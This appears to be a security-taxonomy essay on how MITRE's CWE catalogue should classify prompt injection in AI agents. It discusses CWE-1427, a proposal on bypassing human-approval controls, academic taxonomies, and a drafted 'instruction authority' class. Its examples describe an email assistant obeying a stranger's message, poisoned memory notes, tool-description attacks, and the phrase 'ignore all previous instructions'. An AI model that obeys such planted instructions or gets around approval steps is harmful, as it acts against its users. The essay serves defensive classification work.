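In a draft note of March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, proposed six new weaknesses for AI agents, numbered CWE-AGNT-001 to CWE-AGNT-006. It wrongly argued that CWE has no vocabulary for this kind of manipulation. CWE-1427, which lists "prompt injection" as an alternate term, had been available for 16 months. The Alliance could fairly have objected that CWE-1427 barely mentions tools and leaves out memory. A separate series for agents would also repeat the problem with OWASP's two lists, where the email assistant belongs on both.

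*Bypass of Human Authorization Controls* (cmullaly-mitre, 2025) is a more specific proposal that would cover attacks that get an AI agent to do something dangerous without the required human approval. An outside researcher submitted it on December 24, 2025, and a MITRE account posted it to CWE's public repository. The researcher reported more than 20 such vulnerabilities, most of which let an attacker run code, in products that included Claude, Gemini CLI, Cursor and Copilot.

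There is a need for something like this, since at least six of the records under CWE-1427 describe a missing or bypassed approval step or command check. But a bypass is something an attacker does, and the submission lists four quite different ways it can happen:

- someone configures the product badly;
- the product uses a text pattern that lets too many commands through;
- a second model decides whether a person needs to approve, and decides wrongly;
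- the product shows the person a message unrelated to the real action.

Each has its own fix, and CWE already has entries for permissive patterns (CWE-625) and for interfaces that misrepresent critical information (CWE-451). The proposal would be stronger if it covered only products that let a model's output determine whether the approval step applies. That would describe both the second model and the Strands tools, whose approval step the agent could switch off. The fix would be to have ordinary code determine whether the approval step applies. The copy in the repository records MITRE's acknowledgment of the submission but no decision.

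Other researchers have classified the failures without submitting anything to CWE. Hong and colleagues sort model vulnerabilities into nine classes, separate from their classes for attacks and defenses. They intend each class to name the condition in the model that an attack exploits, but eight of the nine names describe what the attacker does, such as "psychological manipulation" or "role-play exploitation". Some of the definitions are better than the names. Under "format exploitation", they explain that safety training carries over poorly to unusual formats such as tables and tags. A model's maker could address this by training on more formats.

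The ninth class, "overreliance on user instructions", comes closest to data-instruction conflation. Hong and colleagues define it as carrying out instructions "regardless of provenance or privilege", and they consider it the basis of prompt injection and agent hijacking. The definition identifies a cause and fits the email assistant, although the class's name wrongly suggests that the instructions come from the user. It also overstates the problem for current models, which refuse most instructions planted in web pages and email.

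MITRE couldn't adopt the nine classes without changing them. Hong and colleagues give an attack every label that applies, so that a single dominant label doesn't hide the others, while MITRE asks analysts using CWE to identify the root cause. The researchers also caution that their labels don't establish causality. Most of the nine classes concern jailbreaks, which only the model's maker can address.

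*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) sorts vulnerabilities by the layer of the agent they affect. The perception layer includes prompt injection and jailbreaking, and the action layer includes tool misuse and code injection. Of the 85 papers it reviewed, 66% dealt with the perception layer and only 4.7%, or about four papers, with the action layer.

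Classifying a failure by layer shows an engineer where to look but doesn't identify the mistake. The email assistant fails in both layers, first when the model obeys the stranger and then when the product sends the letters. Hossain and colleagues' explanation is more useful than their categories. They attribute the problem to weak isolation between layers, which lets a failure in one spread to the next. A maker can correct weak isolation, so it could be a weakness in CWE's sense.

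### How deep is the distinction between control and data?

MITRE argues against any class based on the difference between instructions and data. In its AI groupings, MITRE treats this difference as less fundamental than AI researchers do, because CWE describes insecure behavior regardless of what causes it.

The way people use agents supports MITRE's position. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 78 papers and found that existing defenses don't account for tasks in which the agent's next step depends on something it reads along the way, such as a configuration file. Most benchmarks also leave out these tasks and test only those that the prompt specifies completely.

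Suppose the user tells the email assistant to open the office manager's message about expenses and follow the steps in it. The assistant fetches the message as data, then treats it as instructions, as the user intended. A stranger could send exactly the same words, so the text alone doesn't show whether the assistant should follow them. A vulnerability class that included every instruction in an email would count a feature that people want as a flaw.

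The best reply is that MITRE and the researchers who complain that models mix control and data use "data" in different senses. MITRE's note is about behavior that a model learned from data rather than behavior that a programmer wrote, and MITRE is right that this difference doesn't justify a new class. The researchers mean the text that a model receives while it is running. Letting a stranger's message direct the product is a behavior, so by MITRE's own method it can have an entry.

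CWE's injection entries also depend on the distinction between a developer's commands and everyone else's input. Without it, command injection and CWE-1427 would be hard to define.

MITRE could answer that the office manager and the stranger differ only in what the user permits them to do, and that CWE already covers permissions through missing authorization and the confused deputy. That answer works well for the stolen letters, but not when the stranger's message makes the assistant misreport what the bank wrote. In that case the stranger controlled what the user was told about someone else's letter, even though the stranger was entitled to send the message, the assistant was entitled to read all the mail, and nobody gained access to anything.

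MITRE is therefore right that the text itself has no fixed dividing line, but existing entries don't cover every failure. It is more defensible to divide the text by source, according to what each source is allowed to direct. The office manager may direct how the assistant handles expenses because the user said so, while the stranger may not direct anything. To maintain this distinction, a product has to track who wrote each passage, and it needs a rule for when to follow an instruction that doesn't depend on how persuasive the instruction is.

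### Correcting CWE-1427 in place

The case for keeping CWE-1427 under command injection is that most of its practical faults are in the notes, which MITRE can change in its next release. Nobody would have to relabel a vulnerability or update any software. As of version 5.0, MITRE still gives the entry's status as "Incomplete", so further work on it would surprise no one. A useful revision would:

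- limit the "High" rating for sanitizing input to input with a fixed format;
- add approval steps and reduced privileges as mitigations, rated as defense in depth;
- include an example in which the product has to accept free text;
- name the entry to use in each of the three cases that the mapping comment excludes;
- update CWE-1426 so that it refers analysts to CWE-1427.

The new mitigations would help other catalogues as well. In D3FEND, its catalogue of defenses, MITRE lists no defensive technique for CWE-1427.

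The entry already contains part of the better wording. In a note on how the weakness arises during design, MITRE blames applications that "do not distinguish between trusted and untrusted input". That phrase describes the email assistant without requiring special elements, and it could replace some of the definition's language about how prompts are constructed.

The mapping comment is harder to correct, because MITRE would have to decide whether indirect prompt injection belongs in CWE-1427. If it does, "neutralization" has to include measures that leave the input unchanged but limit its effects. That might change the entry's meaning enough to require a new number under MITRE's rule. If it doesn't, analysts would need something like CWE-349 for the email assistant, and the label would no longer show that a model was involved. Many existing records under CWE-1427 would also be wrong.

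Notes also have a limited effect on what analysts do. Several CNAs used CWE-1427 for indirect injection and for something close to a jailbreak despite the current comment. MITRE says that since version 5.0, entry pages have defaulted to a "Simple" view that shows only the key elements, so even fewer people may read the details.

Corrected notes would clearly make CWE-1427 more useful for finding a fix. They would also help analysts agree if MITRE settled the question of indirect injection. The entry would still describe the cause poorly, because its name and its parent entry both attribute the failure to missing neutralization.

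### A different parent, or several

CWE allows an entry to have multiple parents, as CWE-1039 and CWE-1434 do. The argument for giving CWE-1427 more than one is that prompt injection combines several familiar mistakes, and a developer who reaches the entry from any of them would find relevant advice. Singh and colleagues take a similar view when they put prompt injection in a category called "Instruction Injection and Confused-Deputy Attacks".

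Some labels reflect the same view. The record for the programming tool Eclipse Theia has two labels that each describe part of what went wrong: CWE-1427 and, according to GCVE, CWE-829, which covers functionality included from an untrusted source.

But a parent in CWE is a more general description of the same weakness, so every case of the child should also be a case of the parent, and adding parents makes the requirements stricter. If CWE-1427 were under both command injection and the confused deputy (CWE-441), every vulnerability with that label should involve both. A user who gets a chat assistant to reveal its system prompt hasn't made it misuse any authority over another system, so that case would no longer fit. Singh and colleagues' own category illustrates the difficulty, since it has confused deputies in its name but CWE-441 is not among its five listed CWE entries.

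Moving CWE-1427 to a single new parent wouldn't work much better. CWE-349, untrusted data accepted with trusted data, fits the test cases best, but it is a base entry like CWE-1427. Protection Mechanism Failure (CWE-693) is too general for a developer to learn anything from. Either move would also remove CWE-1427 from command injection, which is the right parent for forged role markers and for the CWE Differentiator.

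Giving prompt injection a new parent would change statistics that count vulnerabilities by branch. It would do little to help an analyst label a report, because the definition, mitigations and mapping comment would stay the same. On the four tests, the only likely gain is a more accurate account of the cause, and only if a suitable parent existed.

### A class for instructions from the wrong source

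A new class could supply that parent. The strongest argument for one is that different people now record the same mistake under CWE-1427, CWE-1426, CWE-501, CWE-74 or CWE-77, none of which was written to describe it. The following draft shows what such a class might look like.

An entry for this weakness might be named "Improper Enforcement of Instruction Authority in Language Model Input" and placed at the Class level. This example is only an illustration, neither a CWE entry nor a published proposal. It would cover products that give a language model text from sources with different authority but do not limit the effect of instructions in that text to what each source is allowed to direct. It would exclude requests that the model attributes to the right source but should have refused, secrets that a developer put in the prompt, and model output that another component runs or displays unsafely.

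The name follows MITRE's advice, since it states the intended behavior (enforcement), the mistake (improper), the resource (the authority of instructions) and the technology. The description avoids the word "neutralization" and doesn't require an attacker, so it also covers the email client that sent a confirmation because a harmless message contained a request for one. Under this description, a model may follow the office manager's instructions when the user has authorized them. Because the class concerns authority, MITRE could place it under Improper Access Control.

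Four base entries beneath the class would separate the cases by the route the text takes:

| Child | What goes wrong | Most useful repair |
|---|---|---|
| User input | A user's text overrides the developer's instructions | Enforce the user's permissions in code, outside the prompt |
| Third-party content | An email or web page directs the assistant | Require approval, or fix the plan before the model reads the content |
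| Tool descriptions | A tool's maker directs actions unrelated to the tool | Review descriptions, and keep one tool's text from triggering another |
| Saved memory | A note loses its author and passes for the user's wish | Store the author with each note, and confirm notes that came from outside |

The repairs differ enough to justify separate entries, because MITRE expects a base weakness to suggest specific methods of prevention. But the child entries overlap. If a stranger's email causes an assistant to save a false note about the user's accountant, the failure fits both third-party content and saved memory. Analysts would need a rule for choosing between them, such as classifying the failure by the point where the product stopped tracking who wrote the text. In this example, that happened when the assistant saved the note, so the failure would belong under saved memory.

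The specimen classifies real records fairly well. It would group the Vikunja companion tool, Eclipse Theia and OpenClaw, which now have different labels even though all three put an outsider's text where trusted instructions belong. It would exclude Millie, the chatbot whose user phrased a forbidden request so that the model could answer "true".

The Lavish flaw fits the new class's description exactly because the editor accepted prompts from any website, but the real mistake was missing authentication. MITRE would have to tell analysts to prefer the authentication entry whenever ordinary code could have checked who sent the prompt but didn't. Without such a note, the new class could become another label for anything involving a prompt.

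Another objection is that nearly every product with a model would have the weakness. Even a cautious email assistant would have it, because a stranger's mail could still distort its summaries. As with Spectre, such a broad class can still be useful if it gives designers something to do, and three of the four children here would. The user-input child is the weakest of the four, because a developer can keep secrets and permissions out of the prompt but can't stop a user from changing the assistant's tone or topic.

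The new class would also take more work than any other change. A class with four children needs more examples and more agreement than CWE-1427 did, so it would probably take longer to publish. MITRE would also have to decide what to do with CWE-1427. It could keep the entry for fixed-format input and forged markers, which can be neutralized, but it would then have to refer analysts elsewhere for most prompt injections. Someone would need to review the existing records, which would take a few days because there were only 29 in mid-November 2026.

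### Recording the conflation in the new fields

MITRE could also leave the entries where they are and use Schema 8.0 to describe how they relate. It could give CWE-1427 a dimension for the authority of a text's source, mark it as overlapping with CWE-349, and explain how the two differ in a relationship note. As of version 5.0, MITRE has used none of these fields in CWE-1427.

This suits a subject on which researchers still disagree. MITRE wouldn't have to decide whether the failure is injection, misplaced trust or excessive privilege, and it could change a dimension later without retiring a CWE number. It did something similar in April 2026, when it listed CWE-1427 in its new AI view and left it under command injection. A shared dimension could also help researchers find every entry that involves the authority of a source, including older entries unrelated to AI.

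The drawback is that a dimension describes a CWE entry, not an individual vulnerability, and a CVE record contains only the entry's number. If MITRE added the dimension to CWE-1427, it would apply equally to the stolen bank letters, Lavish's missing authentication and the Johnson Controls installer, whose label is probably a typing error. Nobody could use it to count real cases of conflation. An analyst would learn from an overlap between CWE-1427 and CWE-349 only that both entries might apply, which the analyst probably already knew.

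MITRE describes overlaps as uncommon and expects people to use relationship notes infrequently, so it may not want to rely on them for an entry disputed this often. The fields could improve a good definition by making its boundaries explicit, but they don't give a developer another way to fix an email assistant.

### The four changes on the four tests

| Change | Names a cause | Excludes neighbours | Analysts would agree | Points to a fix |
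|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the notes of CWE-1427 | Partly | Partly | Better than now, if indirect injection is settled | Yes |
| Change or add parents | Partly | No | No improvement | No improvement |
| Create a class with four children | Yes | Partly | Plausible but untested | Yes, except for some user input |
| Use dimensions and overlaps | Partly | Partly | Little improvement | No improvement |

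The agreement column contains the least certain judgments, and it is the one MITRE could check before committing itself. Two groups of analysts could label the same set of detailed reports, one using a corrected CWE-1427 and the other a draft of the new class. The set should include awkward cases such as Lavish and the false note in memory, because analysts will agree on a message that says to ignore all previous instructions under almost any definition. CWE's new cross-domain group plans quarterly workshops of about two hours, long enough for a first attempt.

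MITRE could make several of these changes together. Corrected notes would help developers who open CWE-1427 while a working group debates a new class, and the group would have to use the dimensions to state exactly how that class differs from command injection. However, if MITRE rewrote the mapping comment to allow indirect injection before creating a class for it, analysts would have to move the indirect injection records twice.
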